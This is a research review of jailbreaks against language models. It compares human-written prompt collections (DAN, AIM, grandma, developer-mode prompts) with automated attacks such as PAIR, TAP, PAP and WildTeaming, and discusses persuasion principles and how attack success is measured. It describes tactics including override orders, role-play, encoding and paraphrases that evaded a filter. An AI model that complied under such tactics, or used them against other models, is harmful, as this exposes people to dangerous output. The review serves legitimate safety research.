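# Persuasion-based jailbreaks of language models and what human-written jailbreak collections predict about automated attacks

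## Jailbreaks, persuasion and what it means for human tactics to predict automated ones

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with crime, drugs or harassment. People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in late 2022, and within a year researchers had written programs that generate and test them automatically. Many jailbreaks, whether written by people or programs, resemble the ways people persuade each other, such as claiming a credential, saying that everyone else does it, or asking for a small favour before a large one. The subject reached a wider public in 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to pull two models over concerns that users could coax them into revealing security flaws in software, according to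 Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*.

Collections of human-written jailbreaks are plentiful and easy to gather. If the tactics in them predict what automated attacks find, developers can learn much about future attacks from existing prompts. Otherwise, a model that withstands every known human prompt may still be vulnerable to automated attacks.

### Why a reworded request can escape a refusal

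Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and acquires most of its abilities. Instruction training then teaches it to do what users ask. In safety training, developers present harmful requests and reward refusals, usually based on ratings by people or another model. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, which is strongest for requests that resemble those used in safety training.

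That tendency can be far from absolute. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. An automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the share at about 42%. The researchers suspect that safety training had made harmful answers rare without ruling them out, but they leave this as a hypothesis because repeated sampling also yields garbled text that a judge can mistake for compliance.

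Rewording a request changes the odds of a successful jailbreak much faster than repeating it. The two classic explanations of why jailbreaks work come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Newer models have long since surpassed all three, so the paper's success rates are outdated, but researchers still use its explanations.

*Competing objectives* arise when the training that makes a model fluent and helpful conflicts with the training that makes it safe. One of the attacks told the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. Instruction training rewards following harmless formatting instructions like this one, and in the text the model learned from, a refusal rarely follows such an opening. GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but with only 6% when a plain greeting replaced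 the phrase. A similar attack forbade the usual words of refusal and succeeded on 25% of the requests. When the rules encouraged apologies instead, it succeeded on none. These differences amount to only five and eight requests, but both are consistent with the explanation.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises when a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. Large models learn from pretraining to read Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests written that way. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not decode them, so it produced almost no harmful answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the problem, since safety training must cover each new ability. They could not see the companies' training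 data, and they confirmed both explanations only indirectly.

Three years later, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still sorts attacks into the same two categories, and places requests made "for research" or "for educational purposes" under competing objectives. Most persuasion seems to belong there too, because it uses ordinary prose rather than an encoding such as Base64 and, when it works, makes compliance look helpful. The fit is imperfect, since a harmful request that uses an unusual appeal may also fall outside what safety training covered.

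### Seven principles of influence

A persuasion principle is a pattern of social influence that makes people more likely to agree to a request. The best-known list comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who described six principles in his 1984 book *Influence* and later added a seventh, unity. In the words of London Business School's *Influence the ultimate business skill*, they work "beyond evidence and economic self-interest", making people more likely to agree even though the merits of the request have not changed. The everyday examples below for the first five principles come from Cialdini's own page, Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*.

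| Principle | The regularity | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People follow those they take for credible experts or officials | Passers-by more readily give change for a parking meter to a stranger in uniform |
| Commitment | Having taken a position, people try to act in line with it | Four times as many homeowners accepted an ugly road-safety sign on the lawn where they had earlier agreed to a small card in the window |
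| Liking | People prefer to say yes to those they like | Students who looked for something in common before negotiating reached a deal far more often than those who got straight down to business |
| Reciprocity | People feel obliged to return what they receive | Diners tip more when a mint comes with the bill |
| Scarcity | People want more of what they can have less of | Concorde ticket sales took off the day after British Airways announced the end of its London to New York service |
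| Social proof | People judge what is appropriate by what comparable others do | A visitor to a strange town picks the full restaurant over the empty one |
| Unity | People favour those with whom they share an identity | Someone lends a cousin money that they would refuse a stranger |

The lawn sign is also the standard example of foot-in-the-door, which means getting someone to agree to a small request first so that they are more likely to agree to a larger one.

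Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Cialdini, isolated the effect of such cues in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* by comparing prompts matched in length, tone and context, with and without the cue. In the authority test, the same question came from either a stranger or a famous scientist. Across three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, compliance was 35.3% without the cues and 51.3% with them. The team's preferred explanation doesn't require models to feel indebted or flattered. It is that such cues are often followed by agreement in human writing, and that models learn this pattern along with the language.

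### Persuasion, role-play, fiction and encoding

Only some jailbreaks use persuasion. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which turns a list of 40 persuasion techniques into an automatic attack, sorts jailbreaks by how the attacker treats the model. An attacker who sends ciphers, rare languages or gibberish treats it as an algorithm with faulty input handling. One who tells it to play a character or imagine a scene in a novel treats it as a follower of instructions. One who uses persuasion treats it as a conversation partner and offers it a reason to agree.

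Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, make similar distinctions. Their seven-family scheme separates persuasion from impersonation and fiction, from encoding, and from claims of special privilege, such as telling the model it is in a developer mode. They used it to label 1,364 conversations in which 48 students attacked an Italian model, and allowed several labels per conversation because attackers mix tactics.

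These categories still overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues put research settings in the family of impersonation and fiction, but appeals to expert authority under persuasion. A prompt whose writer claims to be a criminologist gathering material for a study has elements of both. Zeng and colleagues list storytelling and framing among their persuasion techniques, although they place fiction outside persuasion. They also class the "grandma exploit", a prompt from Reddit, as persuasion because it appeals to emotion, but in its familiar form it also asks the model to play the grandmother. The share of jailbreaks that a researcher attributes to persuasion therefore depends partly on how the categories are defined.

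### Counting success

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that end in compliance. Studies differ in which they count, and the choice can matter more than the attack. Suppose that someone tries one jailbreak ten times on each of five harmful requests, with these invented results:

| Request | Successes in 10 tries | Do most tries succeed? | Does any try succeed? |
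|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | no | yes |
| C | 2 | no | yes |
| D | 1 | no | yes |
| E | 0 | no | no |
| **Rate** | **15 of 50: 30%** | **1 of 5: 20%** | **4 of 5: 80%** |

The first jailbreak's success rate is 30% per attempt, 20% if a request counts as broken only when most tries succeed, and 80% if one success in ten tries is enough. Another jailbreak that always works on requests A and B and never on the rest scores 40% on all three measures. It scores higher than the first per attempt, but much lower when one success in ten tries is enough.

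The high figure reflects repeated tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2023 study that reported 89% success for its own method, which only varies a model's sampling settings, and 31% for a well-known automated attack that searches for a gibberish suffix. The sampling method had 392 answers per request in which to succeed, while the suffix attack had one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in a large earlier evaluation had scored 88% on that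 model with about as many tries, though under a slightly different judge.

Headline success rates in this field depend on how many attempts are allowed. Zeng and colleagues report a rate of over 92% for persuasive prompts, but allow ten trials. Wei and colleagues' figure of 100% for GPT-4 counts a request as a success if any of 28 attacks works, while the best single attack achieved 94%. Both ways of counting are reasonable, since a real attacker may well try ten times, but the results are not comparable with rates from single attempts. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it fits patient repetition better than skilled attacks, in which people or programs learn from each failure.

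Researchers must also choose how to judge compliance. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the standard varies. Zeng and colleagues counted only responses that got the top score on a five-point harmfulness scale. Meincke and colleagues distinguished refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Wei and colleagues checked only whether the answer was on topic, not whether it was accurate.

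The measured success of persuasive prompts is unusually sensitive to the choice of scoring method. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, which tests eight attacks on three small open models, persuasive prompts rank first with a success rate of 52.7% when a language model scores how specific and convincing the answers are. Under a classifier trained on human preferences, they score 6.7% and tie for fifth. Under a check for refusal phrases, they score 62% but rank seventh, because the test is lax and nearly every other attack scores even higher. The first-place result also calls for caution because the model that scored the answers had written the persuasive prompts.

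Even carefully validated automated judges can inflate success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found them, on average, little better than chance. It included only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to disputed cases, not to judging in general, but disputed cases are the ones that inflate success rates. An attack that produces thousands of answers and keeps the one a judge scores highest will collect the judge's mistakes along with the real successes. In one comparison, the attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for such mistakes and the lowest after it.

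Even a judge with a respectable record can create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = *T* × *a* + *F* × (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true rate, *T* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *F* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. They give the example of two models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. If the judge's mistakes lean towards false alarms on one model and towards misses on the other, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

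### Three meanings of "predict"

Whether human tactics predict automated ones is really three questions, and each has its own test.

**Coverage** is the share of automated attacks that use only tactics already present in human collections. A researcher can measure it by labelling both sets of jailbreaks with the same scheme and counting the automated ones that contain nothing new. Broad labels inflate coverage, because almost any prompt in plain language has some "framing". Zeng and colleagues also gave their program a list of human persuasion techniques, so it was almost certain to use them. A program that arrived at the same tactics without examples would be much better evidence that human tactics predict automated ones, although an attacker model (a language model that writes jailbreaks) may have been trained on human ones in pretraining.

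Human-written jailbreaks predict the **ranking** of automated ones if the tactics that work best for human attackers also work best for programs. Two sets of jailbreaks can use all the same tactics and still differ in which ones succeed. For the reasons above, a fair test needs the same target model, judge and number of tries on both sides. It also needs several wordings of each tactic, because Meincke and colleagues found that the effect of a principle varied substantially with how they put it into a prompt. They warn against reading their results as a general order of strength. A tactic's popularity in a collection is a poor substitute for its success rate, because a collection records what people chose to share.

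**Protection** is the question of whether a defence built on human-written prompts stops automated attacks. It matters most in practice, and answering the other two questions does not settle it. A program may use only familiar tactics but word them differently, and so get past a defence that has learned the familiar wordings. Conversely, a filter that checks the model's answers for harmful content could stop an attack even if no human had ever tried its tactic. The way to test this is to build the defence from one set of prompts and attack it with another, preferably using an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the defence.

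An early case shows that a model can resist one kind of jailbreak and still be vulnerable to others. AIM, a popular role-play prompt from a jailbreak-sharing site, succeeded on 75% of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. The researchers saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and under such prompts it refused even a harmless control question. Yet an attack that combined encoding with instructions about the form of the reply succeeded on 84% of the same requests with Claude, and at least one of the attacks tested succeeded on each request.

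## The first public collections of jailbreak prompts, 2022 to 2023

In 2023, anyone who wanted to jailbreak ChatGPT could copy a prompt from a public forum. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak gained 12,800 members in six months. Other people traded prompts on Discord chat servers, which new members join by invitation, or uploaded them to websites such as FlowGPT.

The three main research collections from this period all drew on Jailbreak Chat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), users submitted prompts and voted them up or down, and the most popular ones appeared at the top of the page. A typical prompt had a blank where the user could insert any request.

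The most widely copied family of prompts was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. These prompts tell ChatGPT to act as another AI called DAN and repeat that this character has no rules. One version also gives the character points and deducts some each time it refuses. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found the earliest copy in their data on Reddit on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants had spread to other Reddit forums and to Discord.

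Users numbered successive versions of DAN like software releases. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried four of them 200 times each. Version 5.0 succeeded 93 times, version 7.0 succeeded 196 times, and version 9.0 succeeded every time. Liu and colleagues attribute the older version's failures to OpenAI's efforts to block it, but the later versions may also have been better written.

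### Three collections

Liu and colleagues collected 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat up to late April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted them by hand into ten patterns, which they grouped into three types. *Pretending* keeps the forbidden question but places it in a game, a story or an experiment. *Attention shifting* gives the model a different task, such as continuing a text or working out what a program would print. *Privilege escalation* tells the model it is in a mode where its restrictions do not apply. A prompt could belong to several types. Of the 78 prompts, 97% involved pretending, 18% privilege escalation and 6% attention shifting.

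Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, gathered 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They sorted each prompt into one of five categories. Nearly half (218) asked the model to simulate another AI or a special version of itself, and 141 used role-play. Another 42 prescribed a form of answer, such as code or a translation, and 37 mixed several strategies. Only 10 disguised the intent of the request, for example as research or a joke.

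Shen and colleagues built the largest collection. They gathered 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own labels. On Discord, for example, they looked for posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", extracted the prompts and reviewed them by hand. They found 1,405 jailbreaks in total. As a check, three people independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

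The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, about 79% of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most authors were amateurs. However, 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most prolific posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), about one and a half times as long as an ordinary shared prompt.

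To find families of prompts, the researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other. They then linked similar pairs into a network and ran a clustering algorithm on it. This produced 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they called "communities". More than 90% of them contained fewer than nine prompts.

Shen and colleagues named the 11 largest clusters and described their strategies. "Basic" contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants. "Advanced" prompts combine an instruction to ignore earlier instructions (prompt injection), a claim that a developer mode is active (privilege escalation), a claim that the model's knowledge is out of date (deception) and a requirement to make up an answer if the model has none. "Virtualization" prompts place the whole attack inside a fictional world. "Exception" prompts present the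 conversation as exempt from the usual ethical rules.

### How well the prompts worked

For their main test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 390 questions from 13 prohibited areas, such as fraud and hate speech, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. The six target models, all now superseded, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 41% without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one. The most effective prompt reached 99.8%.

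The 41% starting point is high because the test included questions that the model answered freely. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying, and jailbreaks lowered the rate to 90%, partly because some of the prompts confused the model about its task. Jailbreaks had a much larger effect on questions about illegal activity, raising the rate from 5% to 52%.

The other two studies found very different success rates. Liu and colleagues' counts give rates of 83% on GPT-3.5 and 66% on GPT-4, excluding two subject areas that neither model restricted. Yu and colleagues report averages of 20% to 29% for their five categories across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, even though they counted any answer other than a refusal as a success. The studies used different questions, judges and possibly model versions, so the gap is weak evidence about the prompts.

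Researchers agree more about which tactics worked best. In Liu and colleagues' test, prompts that asked the model to simulate a superior AI succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 69% for prompts that hid the question in a program. Yu and colleagues also found that prompts asking the model to simulate an AI worked better than those prescribing an answer format, at 27% compared with 20%.

Research framings look like the most persuasive prompts in these collections, but they have the least data, and their results conflict. They had a 93% success rate in Liu and colleagues' test, while the similar "disguised intent" category had a rate of only 21% in Yu and colleagues'. Neither figure is reliable, because the first is based on two prompts and the second on ten.

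### The November 2023 update and the paraphrase test

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but it fell to 10.3% on the version released on 6 November. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time.

The model still answered 42% of harmful questions asked without a jailbreak, so it had not become stricter about them in general. But it refused even a simple addition problem when it came inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves, though OpenAI had not announced one.

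The safeguard was easy to weaken by altering the prompts. The researchers translated them into Chinese and back, asked a language model to reword them, or added random typing errors. Errors in 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, and rewording raised it to as much as 37.6%. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7% when 10% of its words contained errors. It typically took seven to ten paraphrases to find one that beat the original prompt's score, so part of the gain may come from repeated tries. No method returned the average to its March level.

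These paraphrases were a very simple automated attack. They introduced no new tactic, yet the safeguard stopped far fewer of them than of the originals. This is an early example of a case where covering known tactics did not reliably protect against new wordings of them.

### How much of this is persuasion?

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an analysis of attacks on AI applications, describes persona and role-play jailbreaks as social engineering, the security term for manipulating people. By that standard, nearly everything in the three collections is persuasion. In the strict sense, a prompt is persuasion only if it gives some reason to agree, such as a claim of authority or an appeal to sympathy.

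None of the three studies measured persuasion in this sense. The table below matches their categories according to their definitions, and these matches are interpretive. The numbers for Liu and colleagues are based on the number of attempts they report for each pattern, and a prompt can count more than once.

| Kind of move | Liu and colleagues (78 prompts) | Yu and colleagues (448 prompts) | Shen and colleagues (examples from the largest clusters) |
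|---|---|---|---|
| Character or fictional world | Character role play (70), assumed responsibility (62) | Role play (141) | Basic, Virtualization |
| Special mode or simulated AI | Superior model (10), sudo mode (2), simulated jailbreaking (2) | Virtual AI simulation (218) | Advanced |
| Different task or form of answer | Text continuation (3), logical reasoning (2), program execution (2), translation (1) | Structured response (42) | Narrative |
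| A reason why compliance is acceptable | Research experiment (2) | Disguised intent (10) | Exception |

The last row comes closest to persuasion in the strict sense and contains less than 3% of the prompts in each of the first two collections. These shares are minimums, because role-play prompts can also contain appeals. The boundary between the first two rows is also loose. Liu and colleagues classify DAN as a character, while Yu and colleagues classify it as a simulated AI, which helps explain why the second row is so much larger in Yu and colleagues' collection.

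Privilege escalation is the main borderline case. A claim that "developer mode" is active resembles an appeal to authority, especially if the prompt says that the developers created the mode for testing. The most popular prompt on Jailbreak Chat on 9 June 2023 said this. But such prompts also work like a technical command, with which the user switches the model into another state without needing to give a reason. If all privilege escalation counts as an appeal to authority, the persuasive share of Liu and colleagues' collection rises to roughly a fifth.

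The "grandma" prompt combines role-play with an appeal to sympathy. It asks the model to play the grandmother the user is grieving for, which makes a refusal seem unkind. The DAN prompt, by contrast, describes a character without rules but gives the model hardly any reason to play it. The closest it comes to persuasion is taking away points for refusing, which works like a threat.

The prompts' wording supports the view that they contain more description than argument. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) coded Liu and colleagues' prompts sentence by sentence in *JailbreakLens*. In the character role-play prompts, 208 of 530 sentences described the character, and in the "assumed responsibility" prompts, 291 of 581 did. Most of these descriptions presented someone free of ethical constraints. The coding scheme had no label for justifications or emotional appeals, though, so some of those may have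 been labeled as scene-setting.

Yu and colleagues tested which parts of AIM mattered by removing or changing them one at a time. AIM is the role-play prompt that had worked on GPT-4 but not on Claude v1.3 in Wei and colleagues' tests. Deleting every statement that the character was immoral cut the success rate by almost half, and so did deleting the instructions never to refuse. Changing the character's name made little difference. The experiment covered only this prompt and only requests for misinformation.

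### What people choose to share

These collections favour role-play over persuasion for several reasons. Jailbreak Chat ranked prompts by votes, which kept popular ones visible, and Yu and colleagues discarded prompts with negative scores. A prompt also had to be reusable to be worth sharing. A persona that has no rules fits almost any request, whereas a believable reason for wanting one piece of information may not fit any other request. Collections of single prompts also cannot capture the foot-in-the-door technique, which needs a conversation.

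Some people also wrote jailbreak prompts for entertainment. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 entries marked as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' dataset and found only about 900 that a user could combine with any harmful request. They excluded 1,036 prompts from FlowGPT, many of them long stories written to draw out explicit content. These could still count as jailbreaks under a broader definition, but their writers were probably more interested in the story than in finding a general weakness.

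Some effective prompts may never have reached a public collection. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost prompts elsewhere, so that the prompts would escape detection. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that people use more persuasion when they have no famous prompts to copy. The researchers asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story and showed them no examples. Most self-described experts imitated existing jailbreaks, sometimes even reusing the personas' names. Some novices instead invented appeals to danger and protection. One claimed to be under threat and to need the story to stay safe, and another asked for an example to help recognise false reports. Everyone who made such appeals got at least one detailed answer. The experiment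 tested only one task on an old model, but it gives reason to think that public collections understate how readily people turn to persuasion.

One suggestion in a survey after the experiment was to start with a harmless request and move step by step towards the forbidden one, much like the foot-in-the-door technique. Yu and colleagues tried this informally, and the model began refusing halfway through. They also had a program rewrite 766 failed attempts from the experiment, with up to 100 rounds for each, and it succeeded with 729. They had instructed the program to stress that the model must not refuse, to obscure sensitive content and to demand detail, all of which they had learned from human attempts.

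### Later evidence from 2025 and 2026

Jailbreaking has since become a less prominent topic in general ChatGPT forums. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 Reddit posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They grouped jailbreaking with other topics about basic use and adoption, and the group's combined share of posts declined. The decline does not necessarily mean that people attempted fewer jailbreaks. Dai and colleagues stress that posts reflect what users find worth posting, which depends on novelty and strong emotion. Some discussions may also have moved to specialised forums.

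Records of actual conversations avoid part of this problem. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) drew on more than two million conversations with chatbots. By measures such as vocabulary and predictability, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. In the one dataset that allowed a comparison over time, the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. But Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a toxicity detector flagged both the user's and the model's messages. That definition includes mutual swearing and can miss a polite, persuasive request for dangerous information.

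The shared prompts changed slowly, at least during 2023. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and found that the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. This probably understates the change, because the researchers drew about 3,000 of their 3,900 jailbreaks by repeatedly sampling just 76 Jailbreak Chat prompts according to popularity.

In a more recent study, *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, altered them in 71 ways and tested them on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts succeeded. Emotional manipulation succeeded most often, at 4.9%, ahead of role-play at 3.5%, claims of expertise at 3.4% and Base64 encoding at 2.7%.

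Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation had become the main threat, but their evidence is weak. They added the emotional appeals themselves, so the result does not show what the communities had written. The percentages also describe only the most successful alteration in each category. They also report success rates of 11% and 17% for low-risk and moderate-risk prompts, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%.

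Experienced attackers appear to favour other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from specialists who had attacked deployed safeguards, either for Anthropic's bug bounty programme or at the British and American AI safety institutes. Nineteen rely on ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes. The set is also selective, because it includes only fixed templates that software can apply to any request. This excludes persuasive conversations that adapt to the model's replies.

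## Tactics mined from ordinary users' chat logs

Chat logs contain what people typed for their own purposes, so they should reflect what ordinary users try better than public collections, which contain the prompts people chose to share. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched two large sets of logs for jailbreaks and listed the tactics they found. They then built WildTeaming, a program that combines these tactics into new attacks.

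### From chat logs to a list of tactics

The logs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of about a million conversations with various chatbots, and WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Jiang and colleagues took only conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the message or the answer as harmful. They then sent each message to Tulu 2 7B, an open model with light safety training, and kept the 16,854 prompts whose answers an automated judge rated harmful.

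The last filtering step was meant to remove plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse. It probably let some through, because a model with the same training complied with 21% of plain harmful requests in the team's tests. It also favoured tactics that work on a weakly defended model. The researchers used only single messages, so they could not find foot-in-the-door attacks.

The researchers next read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then reduced every prompt to the plain request underneath, compared the two versions, and listed every tactic the writer had added. It could use the 35 existing tactics or define new ones, and it had to quote the passage containing each tactic. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, or 6.3 per prompt.

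Many of these instances described the same tactic in different words. To merge them, the researchers turned each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and grouped definitions with similar embeddings. This produced 5,688 clusters, each of which they count as a distinct tactic.

### The commonest tactics

The 15 commonest tactics account for 77% of occurrences. The table sorts them into four kinds, and this sorting is interpretive.

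| Kind of tactic | Tactics and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction and character | Fictitious scenario (15.5%), giving the model a personality (8.8%), objectifying the character (4.1%) | 28.4% |
| Style, format and distraction | Supplying the answer's opening sentence (8.0%), irrelevant details (7.0%), style rules (2.6%), nesting the request in another task (2.5%), irrelevant instructions (2.5%), output templates (2.4%), a different text format such as a script (1.7%) | 26.7% |
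| Orders | Demanding compliance (8.2%), telling the model to break its rules (3.7%), telling it to ignore earlier instructions (1.7%) | 13.6% |
| Milder or coded wording | Code words (4.3%), softer expressions (4.2%) | 8.5% |

Orders pressure the model, but none of the 15 tactics consists mainly of giving it a reason to comply. In this respect the logs resemble the public collections, where role-play was also far more common than persuasion in the strict sense.

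Social tactics appear further down the list. The 35 hand-written definitions include claiming a good cause, inventing a moral dilemma and asking politely. GPT-4 added several more, such as claiming that a job requires the material, falsely stating that everyone affected has consented, and claiming a higher rank than the model. Other tactics shift responsibility away from the writer and the model, or blame the model for not complying. Claiming a job or rank is close to Cialdini's principle of authority.

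Each of these tactics seems to be rare. In a finer breakdown of the clusters, presenting the request as a scientific study accounts for 0.8%, and setting it within a mentor-student bond accounts for 0.6%. Other clusters may also include some social pressure. For example, the cluster for playing a rule-breaking character includes a definition that involves threatening the model's existence.

Fiction's share, however, may overstate how often people use it as a tactic. Several of the examples of the 35 tactics ask for sexual stories or role-play, and someone who wants an explicit story will ask for fiction anyway. The long FlowGPT stories in Shen and colleagues' collection raised the same problem.

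### Testing the claim that human tactics are more diverse

Jiang and colleagues applied the same labelling to prompts from other sources, including Shen and colleagues' "Do Anything Now" collection and three automated attacks, PAIR, TAP and PAP. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a jailbreak, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker model then revises its prompt until it succeeds or reaches a limit. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by trying several revisions at once and dropping the weak ones. PAP is Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack.

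| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Clusters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | 0.34 |
| WildChat alone | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 | 0.43 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M alone | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 | 0.32 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 0.77 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 0.41 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 0.37 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 0.30 |

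The researchers conclude that ordinary users' prompts contain the richest set of tactics. The raw counts cannot establish this, because the log sample is about 42 times as large as PAIR's, and a larger sample picks up more of the rare tactics.

Dividing by the number of prompts instead tends to favor small samples, because later prompts mostly repeat tactics found in earlier ones. By this measure, the most diverse source in the study would be a set of five prompts from another benchmark, which contains five clusters.

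A fair test would draw 400 prompts at random from the logs, count their clusters, and repeat this many times to get an average. The published figures don't give that average, but they do give a minimum for it. Suppose a source has *N* prompts and *C* clusters. Every cluster occurs in at least one prompt, so a random sample of *n* prompts includes any given cluster with a probability of at least *n*/*N*. The expected number of clusters in the sample is therefore at least

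*C* × *n*/*N*

For 400 prompts from the "Do Anything Now" set, the minimum is about 306 clusters, nearly twice PAIR's 162. The minimum for WildChat is 174, also above PAIR's count. For the two logs combined, the minimum is only 135, which is too low to show whether they have more clusters than PAIR. But the true average is probably much higher because common tactics occur in many prompts, so equal-sized samples would probably show more clusters in the human prompts.

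It is less certain that more clusters means more tactics. GPT-4 did the labelling, and its instructions encouraged it to find many tactics. It was told that every prompt was a jailbreak, told to list tactics exhaustively, and shown a worked example with five tactics in one short prompt. It found about two tactics per prompt even in three safety-training datasets that Jiang and colleagues consider not adversarial enough. GPT-4 labelled all sources the same way, but longer prompts gave it more passages to label.

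The clustering also seems to split tactics too finely. PAP works from a list of 40 persuasion techniques, yet its prompts produced 118 clusters. Some of these may be tactics that the attacker model added, but others are probably the same technique described differently. In the finer breakdown of tactics from the chat logs, two of the 20 largest clusters are about coded language.

The log prompts also came from many people, while each automated method in the comparison is a single program. PAIR, for example, can write all its prompts with one attacker model following one set of instructions. Several programs with different instructions might together produce a much wider range of prompts.

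These totals do not show how many clusters the two sources share, so the logs could contain 5,688 tactics and still lack some of PAIR's 162.

### Recombining human tactics into an automated attack

The second half of the study uses the human tactics in an automated attack. WildTeaming picks tactics at random and has an attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, rewrite a plain harmful request using them. Two filters then discard prompts that are off topic or no longer make a harmful request. Unlike PAIR, WildTeaming writes its prompts without using the target model's answers.

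Jiang and colleagues compared WildTeaming with PAIR on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, using the same attacker model for both. Each WildTeaming prompt combined three random tactics with a fixed one, which was to supply the opening of the answer. They included this tactic every time because PAIR also relies on it. All six target models are now superseded.

The researchers measured diversity as well as success. For each number from one to five, they calculated the share of requests for which an attack found at least that many different successful prompts within 30 tries, then averaged the five shares. Two prompts counted as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75.

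| Target model | Success rate, WildTeaming / PAIR | Diversity score, WildTeaming / PAIR | Distinct tactics, WildTeaming / PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93.1% / 94.3% | 88.1% / 59.5% | 55 / 27 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 96.9% / 95.0% | 87.8% / 62.1% | 61 / 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.0% / 95.6% | 89.2% / 65.0% | 52 / 30 |
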